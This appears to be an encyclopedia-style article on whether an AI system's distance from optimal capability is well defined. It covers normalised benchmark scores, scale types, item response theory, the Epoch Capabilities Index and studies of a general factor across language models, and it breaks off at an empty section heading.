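# Whether an AI system's distance from optimal capability is a well-defined quantity

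## What it means to say how far an AI system is from optimal

An AI system's distance from optimal capability is the gap between how well it performs and how well the best possible system could perform. Claims about this gap are common. The developers of a test, for example, report that the best model could still gain 45 points on it, and forecasters argue about how much AI can improve before it reaches physical limits. Researchers disagree about whether such claims refer to one definite quantity or to a different quantity for each task and scoring method.

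### Terms

*Capability* means what a system can do on a stated set of tasks under stated conditions, including tools, time, money and the number of attempts. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database engine. It gives each AI system 4 to 18 hours per task and scores the finished work on test cases the system has not seen.

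A *task distribution* is a set of tasks together with the weight each one gets in an average. The 26 tasks in OWE-Bench count equally, and eight of them concern software, so software gets 31% of the weight in the overall result.

The *optimum* is the best performance any system could reach on a task under stated limits. The *ceiling* is the value evaluators treat as the top of the scale. The two sometimes coincide, as on a set of chess puzzles, where no system can do better than solving them all. Elsewhere the ceiling may be an expert's result, an engineering estimate or a target chosen by the test's designers, and a good enough system may exceed it. *Headroom* is the gap between a system's score and either the ceiling or the optimum, so a reader needs to know which one the writer means. A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate strong models from one another. The International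 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators of cutting-edge models in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) to check for saturation before they choose a test. Models that have used up a benchmark's headroom may still be far from the optimum at the wider ability its designers wanted to measure.

### Capability scores and distances

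People often confuse an AI system's distance from optimal with its aggregate capability score. The score summarises how the system does across many tasks and is mainly used to rank systems. The distance compares the system with the best possible performance, which perhaps no system has reached yet. Either can exist without the other. Race officials rank marathon runners without knowing the fastest marathon a human body could run, and a program can play perfect noughts and crosses without having an overall capability score.

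A percentage score is easy to mistake for a distance from optimal. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides artificial general intelligence (AGI) into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. By this method, OpenAI's older models GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored 27% and 57%, according to AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. The standard is a well-educated adult, so GPT-5's 43-point shortfall is its distance from a human level. A system could score 100% and still be far below the optimum on every task in the battery.

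Some writers do try to estimate the distance to the limit itself. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher labels a rough research note, measures this distance in effective compute, meaning the amount of computation adjusted for how well the software uses it. A human uses roughly 10²⁴ operations to learn over a lifetime. The note assumed that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹, five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might add another four to ten, for a total of nine to fifteen and a midpoint of about twelve. Better chip technology might add about six more. These figures measure what goes into a system. Estimating how much better the system would be at chemistry or law also requires a curve from effective compute to performance, which the note does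 not supply.

How far possible intelligence extends above the human level is a separate question from how widely human ability varies. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* addresses the second question and leaves the first aside. It argues that the spread of human ability is substantial compared with the range of ability below it, but concedes that there is no good global metric for comparing different organisms.

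### The normalised score

Most benchmarks that report headroom use some version of one formula. Let r be the system's result on a task, b the baseline (the result of the starting material, or of doing nothing) and c the ceiling. The normalised score is

(r − b) / (c − b)

which is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the ceiling. A system that starts from a baseline of 20, with a ceiling of 100, and reaches 60 has covered half the distance.

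Cole and colleagues clip this score to between 0 and 1, then average it over their 26 tasks. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 54.6%, which is 45.4 points short of the ceilings. Because of the clipping, a system that beats a ceiling gets the same score as one that just reaches it. They also warn that their scores compare the remaining room "only roughly", since systems may be unable to reach some ceilings and may exceed others.

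The fixed points on the scale are conventions that differ between benchmarks. *AIM* (2026) gives a program 0.5 for matching a human-written reference solution and higher scores for beating it. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026), a benchmark of search problems, a system scores 0.6 for matching a standard algorithm; where no attainable optimum is known, the score approaches 1 exponentially as results improve. *OR-License* (2026) compares the system's result with an expert's as a ratio, so 1 means parity and higher scores are possible. A score of 0.5 therefore means halfway to the ceiling in OWE-Bench, level with a human reference in AIM, and half the expert's quality in OR-License.

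### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The formula uses subtraction and division, which are not meaningful for every set of numbers. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens introduced the usual classification of measurement scales in 1946, and temperature illustrates the three types that matter for capability.

If someone sorts days into cold, mild and hot and numbers them 1, 2 and 3, the numbers form an ordinal scale. Only their order matters, so 1, 5 and 100 would work equally well. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which equal differences in the number are equal differences in temperature. The steps from 10 °C to 20 °C and from 20 °C to 30 °C are equal, and they stay equal in Fahrenheit, where the three readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 is twice 10 while 68 is not twice 50, so ratios depend on the unit. Meaningful ratios require a scale with a true zero, such as kelvin, which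 starts at absolute zero. 10 °C and 20 °C are about 283 and 293 kelvin, so the warmer day is about 3.5% hotter. Kelvin is therefore a ratio scale, as are the scales for mass and duration.

Narens (1981) defines scale types by which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them. A ratio scale allows only multiplying every number by the same positive constant, which changes the unit. An interval scale also allows adding a constant, which moves the zero. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order.

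The normalised score requires only an interval scale. If every value x becomes kx + m, the m cancels in both differences and the k cancels in the division, so the fraction stays the same. An ordinal scale is too weak. Stretching the range below r and squeezing the range above it keeps every system in the same order but can move the fraction to any value between 0 and 1, so "halfway to the ceiling" has no meaning on such a scale.

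A benchmark percentage is sound as a count of correct answers, which has a true zero and equal steps. Treating it as a measure of ability is an inference, as Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position*, and that inference depends on a theory of what ability is. Plain averaging treats all questions as equally informative. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, does not make that assumption, so two AI systems with the same percentage of correct answers can receive different ability estimates.

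### A worked example

Suppose an AI system rewrites a program and cuts its running time from 10 seconds to 2.5 seconds, making it 4 times as fast. The best version anyone has written takes 2 seconds, which is 5 times as fast as the original. The necessary arithmetic takes the processor at least 1 second, so the physical bound is 10 times the original speed.

The system has gained 3 of the 4 units of speed that separate the original from the best known version, or 75%. It has gained 3 of the 9 units between the original and the bound, or 33%. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, it has covered log 4 / log 10 of the distance to the bound, or 60%. Measured by run time, it has removed 7.5 of the 9 seconds between the original and the bound, or 83%.

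| Quantity | Share of the way to the best known result | Share of the way to the physical bound |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 75% | 33% |
| Logarithm of speed | 86% | 60% |
| Run time | 94% | 83% |

All six figures are correct. The spread comes from the choice of quantity rather than from poor measurement, since speed and run time are both ratio scales. That choice depends on what someone wants the program for. A company that wants to run as many jobs as possible on one machine cares about speed. If it has a fixed number of jobs and pays for computing by the second, its bill is proportional to run time. The logarithm suits a programmer who finds each doubling of speed about as hard as the last.

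The columns differ for another reason: the optimal speedup is known only to lie between 5 times, which someone has already achieved, and 10 times. Measured by speed, the system has therefore covered between 33% and 75% of the true distance, and nobody can narrow this range without writing a faster program or proving a tighter bound.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), from the chip company Nvidia, shows the same problem in real programs. It collects 235 small programs for graphics processors and calculates for each a run time that the hardware cannot beat. How much an AI system sped the programs up was almost unrelated to how close the results came to that bound, with a correlation of 0.10 on logarithmic scales. A program could be 10 times as fast as the original and still take more than 10 times as long as the bound. The paper's score is 0.5 for a baseline program and 1 for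 a program at the bound, and a second saved near the bound raises it more than a second saved far from it. With the original program as baseline, the rewritten program in the earlier example would score 0.86. Cutting the run time from 10 seconds to 9 would add 0.03 to the score, and cutting it from 2 seconds to 1 would add 0.10.

### What a distance from optimal needs

Even for a single program, a distance from optimal needs a scale with meaningful steps and an upper end. A claim about a whole system also needs weights on the tasks, and any claim about distance from optimal needs stated limits on resources.

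Which of two systems is closer to optimal can depend on both the scale and the weights. Suppose two systems each try to speed up the same two programs, and the bound for each program is 10 times its original speed. System A makes both programs 4 times as fast, while system B makes one 9 times as fast and leaves the other unchanged. With equal weights, B has covered an average of 44% of the distance to the bound and A 33% when distance is measured in speed. On the logarithmic scale, A has covered 60% and B 48%. All the scales agree on which system did better on any single program, because they all preserve order, so they can disagree only when results are averaged across programs. Giving three quarters of the weight to the program that B improved puts B ahead on the logarithmic scale too, by 72% to 60%.

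The choice of tasks also affects how much headroom a system appears to have. Cole and colleagues rejected a task if a leading AI system averaged two thirds of the way from baseline to ceiling over three attempts. They acknowledge that this filter partly explains the low scores. Claude Fable 5.2 has 45 points left on engineering problems selected because current systems found them hard, and it might have fewer left on typical engineering work.

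Resource limits affect both a system's score and the optimum it is compared with. Taking the best of eight attempts at each task raises Fable's average from 54.6% to 68.3% and cuts its headroom by almost a third. Changing the time limit can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 5 to 7 points above Fable with an eighth of the full time limit or less, but Fable led by 10 with the full limit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft task when the researchers told it that it had eight hours instead of four, even though no run used up its time. The optimum also depends on the limits, because the best aircraft design that any system could produce in an hour is presumably worse than the best it could produce in a year.

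Part of a measured gap may come from the evaluator. The International Network's guide warns that evaluators can misjudge a model badly if they do not work at elicitation, the search for prompts and settings that bring out what the model can do. Jo and Wilson treat an observed score as the sum of the model's underlying ability, random error, and shifts due to the wording of the question, the model's settings and the surrounding context. Repeating the test under the same conditions averages out the random error but not the shifts.

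Researchers take four broad views of what can meet these requirements. Supporters of a single capability scale estimate one number per system from its results on many benchmarks. Others prefer a profile of separate abilities because a system can be strong in one and weak in another. Researchers who take a more theoretical approach define an optimum over all possible tasks, giving simple ones more weight. The most restrictive view is that an optimum exists only for individual tasks where a proof, a physical law or a complete search determines the best possible result.

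## The case for a single capability scale

One benchmark can compare AI models only over a narrow range of ability. If it is far too hard, a weak model and a much weaker one both score 0%. Benchmarks also become too easy, and most saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Often, a model from 2023 and one from 2026 were never tested on the same benchmark, or one of them got nearly everything right.

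Supporters of a single capability scale combine many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI publishes such a score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and compares it to an IQ test. Epoch AI aims to measure a broad ability that helps with many tasks, so a model that excels in one narrow field may still get a low score.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They say outright that one number does not describe everything a model can do, but they argue that even the simplest possible version is informative, because it ranks models much as experienced users do and predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. It is also inexpensive, because it reuses existing results. The method assumes nothing about how capability grows with time or computing power, so if the scores rise in a straight line from year to year, that is a finding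 rather than a result of the method's assumptions.

A single scale also deals with part of the weighting problem. The ECI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' results, and models score higher for doing well on harder benchmarks. People still choose the benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, but Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning.

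### Item response theory

The ECI is based on item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams. A mark of 70% on a hard paper may reflect more ability than 85% on an easy one.

The simplest version is the one-parameter model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. Each student has an ability θ and each question a difficulty d. The probability of a correct answer is

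P = σ(θ − d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped, equals 50% when x is 0, and approaches 100% as x rises and 0% as x falls. A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%.

In the Rasch model, the odds of a right answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) are e^(θ − d), where θ is the student's ability and d is the question's difficulty. One more unit of ability multiplies these odds by e, or about 2.72, on every question. An examiner can therefore compare two students who answered different questions, provided the examiner can work out the relative difficulty of those questions from other students' results.

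Chess players will recognise the Rasch model as the Elo rating system. In its usual form, a player with rating R₁ has an expected score against a player with rating R₂ of

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂)/400))

Dividing both ratings by about 174 turns the Elo formula into the Rasch formula, with the opponent in place of the question. A correct answer counts as a win over the question, and a lead of 174 rating points gives the same 73% chance of success as an ability one unit above the question's difficulty. Ho and colleagues point out that even chess puzzles have Elo ratings. The main difference is that Elo ratings change after each game, while an IRT analysis usually fits all the results at once.

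The two-parameter model, which the statistician Allan Birnbaum developed in the 1960s, adds a discrimination a for each question:

P = σ(a(θ − d))

If a question's discrimination, a, is large, the chance of a right answer rises steeply with ability near the question's difficulty, so the question separates students just above that level from students just below it. If a is near zero, strong and weak students do about equally well on the question. Discrimination also affects ability estimates. Under the Rasch model, two students who answer the same questions and get the same number right always receive the same estimate. The two-parameter model weights each right answer by the question's discrimination, so the student who got the more discriminating questions right receives the higher estimate.

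### Using IRT on individual questions

Evaluators who have a record of every answer can use the two-parameter model to find bad questions. If strong AI models get a question wrong more often than weak ones, its fitted discrimination will be negative, and a likely reason is a mistake in the answer key. A discrimination near zero may mean that the wording is ambiguous or that everyone is guessing. A person still has to read each flagged question to find out what is wrong.

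IRT can also shorten a test. The information that one answer gives about ability is a²p(1 − p), where p is the chance of getting the question right. This is largest when p is 50%, so a question that a model has an even chance of answering correctly gives about as much information as five that it would get right 95% of the time, or 25 that it would get right 99% of the time. An adaptive test therefore chooses each question to match the current estimate of the model's ability. Ho and colleagues cite several projects that fit IRT to the questions in language-model benchmarks, including some designed to evaluate models with fewer questions.

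### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI uses the two-parameter model with whole benchmarks in place of questions. The expected score of AI model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability (its ECI), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows what the slope does by comparing WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

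| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is the better test for ranking two models near 145, and WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

All the capabilities, difficulties and slopes are unknown, so Epoch AI estimates them together. Its Bayesian method starts with a wide range of possible values and uses the scores to narrow it. A model's ECI is the average of the values that remain plausible, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the method's assumptions hold. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, developers or computing power. It also requires every slope to be positive, so a more capable model has a higher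 expected score on every benchmark.

Nobody tests every model on every benchmark, so the method relies on models that have taken several. In Epoch AI's early data, Llama 2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, scored 17% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-5 has no GSM8K score, but it scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder set of competition problems that Llama 2-7B did not take. GPT-4o mini took both tests, scoring 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, so its capability must be well above the difficulty of the first and well below that of the second. This gives an idea of how far apart the two tests are in difficulty, and therefore how far apart Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 are in capability. Four other models took both tests, and other benchmarks provide further links. The fitted capability scores were 98 for Llama 2-7B, 126 for GPT-4o mini and 150 for GPT-5.

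The equation does not determine a zero or a unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, to 150. The Celsius scale was similarly fixed by assigning 0 and 100 to the freezing and boiling points of water. The scores of these two models therefore have no margin of error, and the margin of error for any other model applies to its position relative to them.

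Epoch AI treats the result as an interval scale, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On any one benchmark, both rises multiply the odds of success by the same factor. Whether they are equal in a wider sense depends on whether the logistic curve is the right one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index used 39 benchmarks in an early version and 41 in Epoch AI's *Overview*. GPT-4 scored 126 on its release in March 2023. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. Before those two results, Epoch AI calculated that the top score since September 2024 had risen by about 14 points a year among reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and by 6 points a year among other models. OpenAI has adopted a version of the index for its own models,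 the "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index", which appears in a safety report that Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Small differences in ECI mean little. In Epoch AI's summer 2026 list, four models scored between 161 and 163, each with an interval about six points wide. Using the Bayesian method, which allows a more direct comparison, Bogaart and colleagues estimated a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A model's score can also change when the model does not, because each new result is added to a fit of all the data. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra a score of 166, three points below its later score.

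### What the index loses by using whole benchmarks

Ho and colleagues used overall benchmark scores because question-level results are not available for many benchmarks, and they wanted to cover a wide range of tasks and difficulties. For MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the method uses one average over roughly 16,000 questions, so it cannot detect a question with a wrong answer key.

The slope also means something different for a benchmark than for a single question. For a single question, a shallow slope indicates that the question separates strong from weak test-takers poorly. A benchmark can have a shallow slope even if each of its questions separates them sharply. If the questions range from very easy to very hard, each gain in capability lets a model answer only a few more of them, so the total score rises slowly.

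A more serious problem is that the ECI depends partly on how test designers group questions into benchmarks. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the halves together get about twice the weight of the original, even though no model's answers have changed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend moving to question-level data where possible.

### How well one number predicts performance

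Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind tested the approach on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared prediction errors, rather than by the later Bayesian method. On their scale, the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense language test, is 0. GPT-4 scored 1.60, and GPT-5 scored 2.65 at a high reasoning setting.

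They first checked whether the rankings looked right. GPT-5 ranked above OpenAI's earlier o3, and the hardest tier of the research-mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was rated much harder than a test of visual physics. This is weak evidence, since a plain average of a few good benchmarks might have produced the same order. They also suspect the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well so far.

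They then compared predicted with actual scores. R², the usual measure of fit, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. It averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. One number per model therefore accounts for most of the variation, although the predictions were helped by being tested on the same scores used in the fit. Some errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse.

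The most demanding test used results from outside the 38 benchmarks. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of METR's models to fit a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon. On the other 40%, the line had an R² of 0.85. When individual benchmarks replaced the combined scale, the median R² was 0.62 across the 18 with enough data. FrontierMath had a higher R² than the combined scale, at 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

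This is good evidence that the index captures something beyond the benchmarks used to build it. It is weaker evidence than 0.85 suggests, because both measures have risen over time, and two quantities that rise together will correlate even if they have little else in common. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, so the test does not show that the scale predicts performance in law or nursing.

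Ho and colleagues used the scale to measure trends that no single benchmark covers. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This is roughly 13 ECI points a year, close to Epoch AI's later figure for reasoning models.

They also estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. They assumed that C = k log F + b, where F is the computation used in training and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in a family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This estimate is very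 uncertain. Depending on which Llama family is used to estimate k, the plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50.

### Why the scale has no top

The ECI can rank models and track their progress, but it does not define an optimum. To see why, suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 per ECI point.

| ECI | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 150 | 50% |
| 160 | 73% |
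| 170 | 88% |
| 180 | 95% |
| 200 | 99.3% |

The first 10 points above 150 add 23 percentage points to the score. The 20 points from 180 to 200 add about 4. Solving the equation for capability gives the ECI that a model needs for any expected score s:

C = D + (1/α) ln(s / (1 − s))

A score of 99% requires an ECI of 196, 99.9% requires 219, and 99.99% requires 242. Each further tenfold reduction in the error rate requires another 23 points. As s approaches 100%, the denominator 1 − s approaches zero and the required capability grows without limit. No finite ECI gives an expected score of 100%, and for any ECI there is a higher one with a better expected score on every benchmark.

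Distance from optimal cannot be expressed in ECI points because, as Epoch AI notes, the index has no maximum, like Elo. The normalised score (r − b) / (c − b) requires a ceiling c. If c is infinite, every model has covered 0% of the distance, whether its ECI is 100 or 174. The lack of a maximum is an advantage for ranking and tracking models, because the scale can continue upwards as long as someone keeps writing harder benchmarks.

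A perfect score requires infinite capability because the curve is logistic, but the capability scale would have no top even without that curve. Ho and colleagues started from a simpler idea, in which a benchmark score rises in a straight line and stops at 100%. In the example, a line as steep as the middle of the curve would reach 100% at an ECI of 170. Models at 170 and 200 would then both get full marks, but a harder benchmark could still separate them.

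The scale has no top because of its form, and it would have none even if physics or logic strictly limited what any system can do. The missing top therefore does not show that AI can improve forever. We cannot tell from the benchmark scores where on the scale such a limit would fall.

Before fitting the data, Epoch AI lowers any score above 99.9% to 99.9%, because its statistical method cannot handle a score of exactly 100%. It also includes a model only if at least four of the model's normalised scores are between 10% and 90%. A model that answered every question on every benchmark correctly would therefore get no ECI until harder benchmarks became available.

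Errors in a benchmark cause the opposite problem. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer will score about 95%. On the benchmark in the example, that score corresponds to an ECI of about 179, so a model that answers every question correctly would appear to have moderate room to improve.

A high ECI does not guarantee a given standard of work either. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

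The index can still give a model's expected shortfall on a particular benchmark. A model with an ECI of 174 would fall 8 percentage points short of full marks on the benchmark with a difficulty of 150, and 83 points short on one with the same slope and a difficulty of 190.

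## Whether AI systems have one general ability or many

A single score such as the ECI is most informative if AI systems that are good at one kind of task are also good at others. If coding, reading and spatial reasoning improve independently, one number per system is only an average, and each ability needs its own estimate of distance from optimal capability. The debate is partly about what "general" means and whether any finite system can be general, and partly about how test scores correlate, which psychologists have studied in humans since 1904.

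### Whether any system can be general

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that human intelligence is specialised and only seems general to humans. People are bad at chess, for example, because the brain has too little memory to search through many possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting intelligently in every computable environment (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he considered a system general if its design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In his view, human brains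 and large AI models both come close to this.

This definition concerns what a system could learn, so a system can meet it while doing many things badly. A month later, at Davos, Hassabis called the AI systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level artificial general intelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

LeCun and three co-authors make the opposing case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if a brain could in principle learn anything computable, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny share of possible problems. For example, they say Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because he would lose to a program that is not particularly difficult to write. Hassabis accepts that Carlsen may not play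 optimally, but thinks it more remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

Both sides agree that finite systems cannot be excellent at everything, so the dispute is partly about terminology. The practical question is whether a system that does many tasks has to do each of them worse. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, no method of learning or search beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. For example, if every possible string of 0s and 1s is equally likely, every rule for predicting the next digit is right half the time.

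The theorem is weak evidence about real AI systems, because almost all of those strings have no pattern, while real problems have patterns, some of which recur across many tasks. The theorem therefore leaves open whether one system could be close to optimal at both chemistry and law.

The evidence from actual systems is mixed. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which predicted protein structures far better than earlier programs because its designers built it for that one job. They also cite negative transfer, where training a network on one task makes it worse at another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives the counterexample of models that learned to predict ordinary web text and overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a single system might match a specialist if it developed specialised internal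 parts. This makes their position hard to test, since they could describe any successful general system as a collection of specialists.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik also denies that there is any general intelligence, "artificial or natural". Gopnik's reason is that abilities can conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but the same flexibility makes them poor long-term planners. If AI systems face similar trade-offs, no single system can be optimal at everything, and moving a system closer to the optimum on one ability may require moving it further away on another.

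### Learning a skill and having it

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how difficult it was to generalise from that experience. Suppose two AI systems both score 80% on a set of puzzles, one after practising on a million similar puzzles and the other on ten. They have the same capability on that benchmark, but by Chollet's definition the system that needed only ten is far more intelligent.

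Goldfeder and colleagues also want to measure how quickly a system learns. They propose that the field aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform humans at anything humans do and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot. Unlike Chollet, they do not want human performance to be the standard. They leave others to decide which tasks are useful, so their measure still depends on a choice of tasks.

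*A Definition of AGI* measures what AI systems can already do, compared with an educated adult. It covers ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. The researchers adapted tests that psychologists give to people. The models' results were very uneven, with high scores on knowledge but severe gaps elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories. In August 2026 the project's website still gave no scores for models after GPT-5, so the results describe AI as it was in 2025.

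Goldfeder and colleagues object that an educated adult is not a general standard, and that using one as the standard leaves out everything humans cannot do. This objection matters little to someone who only wants to know how AI compares with people.

### How closely test scores rise together

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in a narrower sense. The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and in 1904 he suggested that a single underlying trait explained this. In modern data, people's scores on different cognitive tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. The general factor, the single dimension that accounts for most of this correlation, explains 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

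Generality in this sense is separate from the level of performance. A group of AI systems that all perform badly on every task would show a strong general factor if the systems that did least badly on one task also did least badly on the others.

To look for a general factor, researchers first rescale each test so that its scores have the same average and spread. They then find the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much as possible of the variation between systems. This sum is called the first principal component. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

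(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With five tests, a correlation of 0.5 gives a share of 60%. The share is still 20% when the tests are uncorrelated, because each of the five components then accounts for a fifth of the total. Percentages from five tests and from twelve are therefore not strictly comparable. Factor analysis, a related method, excludes variation specific to each test and usually gives a somewhat lower figure.

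Several papers have applied these methods to AI models. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) used a public leaderboard of open models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used similar data but removed near-copies of the same model. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for well-known models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) took scores from a leaderboard whose operator runs every test itself, and counted each reasoning setting of a model separately.

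| Study | AI models or settings | Tests | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

All of these figures are well above the 40% to 50% typical of humans. The statistical model that fit Ilić and Gignac's data had a general factor and one weaker factor that combined knowledge with reading. They had expected four separate abilities beneath the general factor (reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics), but that model did not fit. They doubt that a strong general factor amounts to intelligence. It may instead reflect what they call achievement, meaning expertise that an AI system acquired in training.

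### Why the factor looks so strong

Some of the correlation arises because the tests are similar. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests consisted of questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, as did 19 of Ilić's 22. Ilić checked the result by drawing two separate sets of ten tests at random and calculating a general factor from each. The two factors correlated at 0.99, but 57 of the 60 tests available for the draw came from MMLU, so the check mostly compared MMLU questions with other MMLU questions. Ilić and Gignac concede that their factor may be somewhat inflated, since none of their tests covered spatial ability.

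*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten popular benchmarks, and took this as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Epoch AI's data for the ECI are more varied, including tests of vision, computer use and video games, and the first component explained only about half of the variation in them. However, Epoch AI had to fill gaps in the data with estimates based on similar models.

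Near-copies of the same model matter less. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and got much the same results whether they kept 2,415, 1,599 or 591 of them.

Release dates matter more, because newer models are better at almost everything. When Krakauer corrected for this by measuring how far each model was above or below the trend for its release date, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu's similar correction lowered the general factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 entries, though, the plausible range for that change ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Zhu also warns that the correction removes real progress, because newer models have better data and training methods. A general factor remained in both studies, so good models are broadly better than others of the same age.

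Krakauer argues that the general factor is now breaking up. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. But the last figure is based on only four models. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models, the first component explained at least 64% of the variation about one time in 20, and this would happen more often with four models. The fall from 92% to 77% between the first two periods on five benchmarks is better supported, because each period includes seven models. It may still have a simple cause, since when most models score above 90% on a benchmark, little variation is left to correlate with other benchmarks.

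### One factor without one cause

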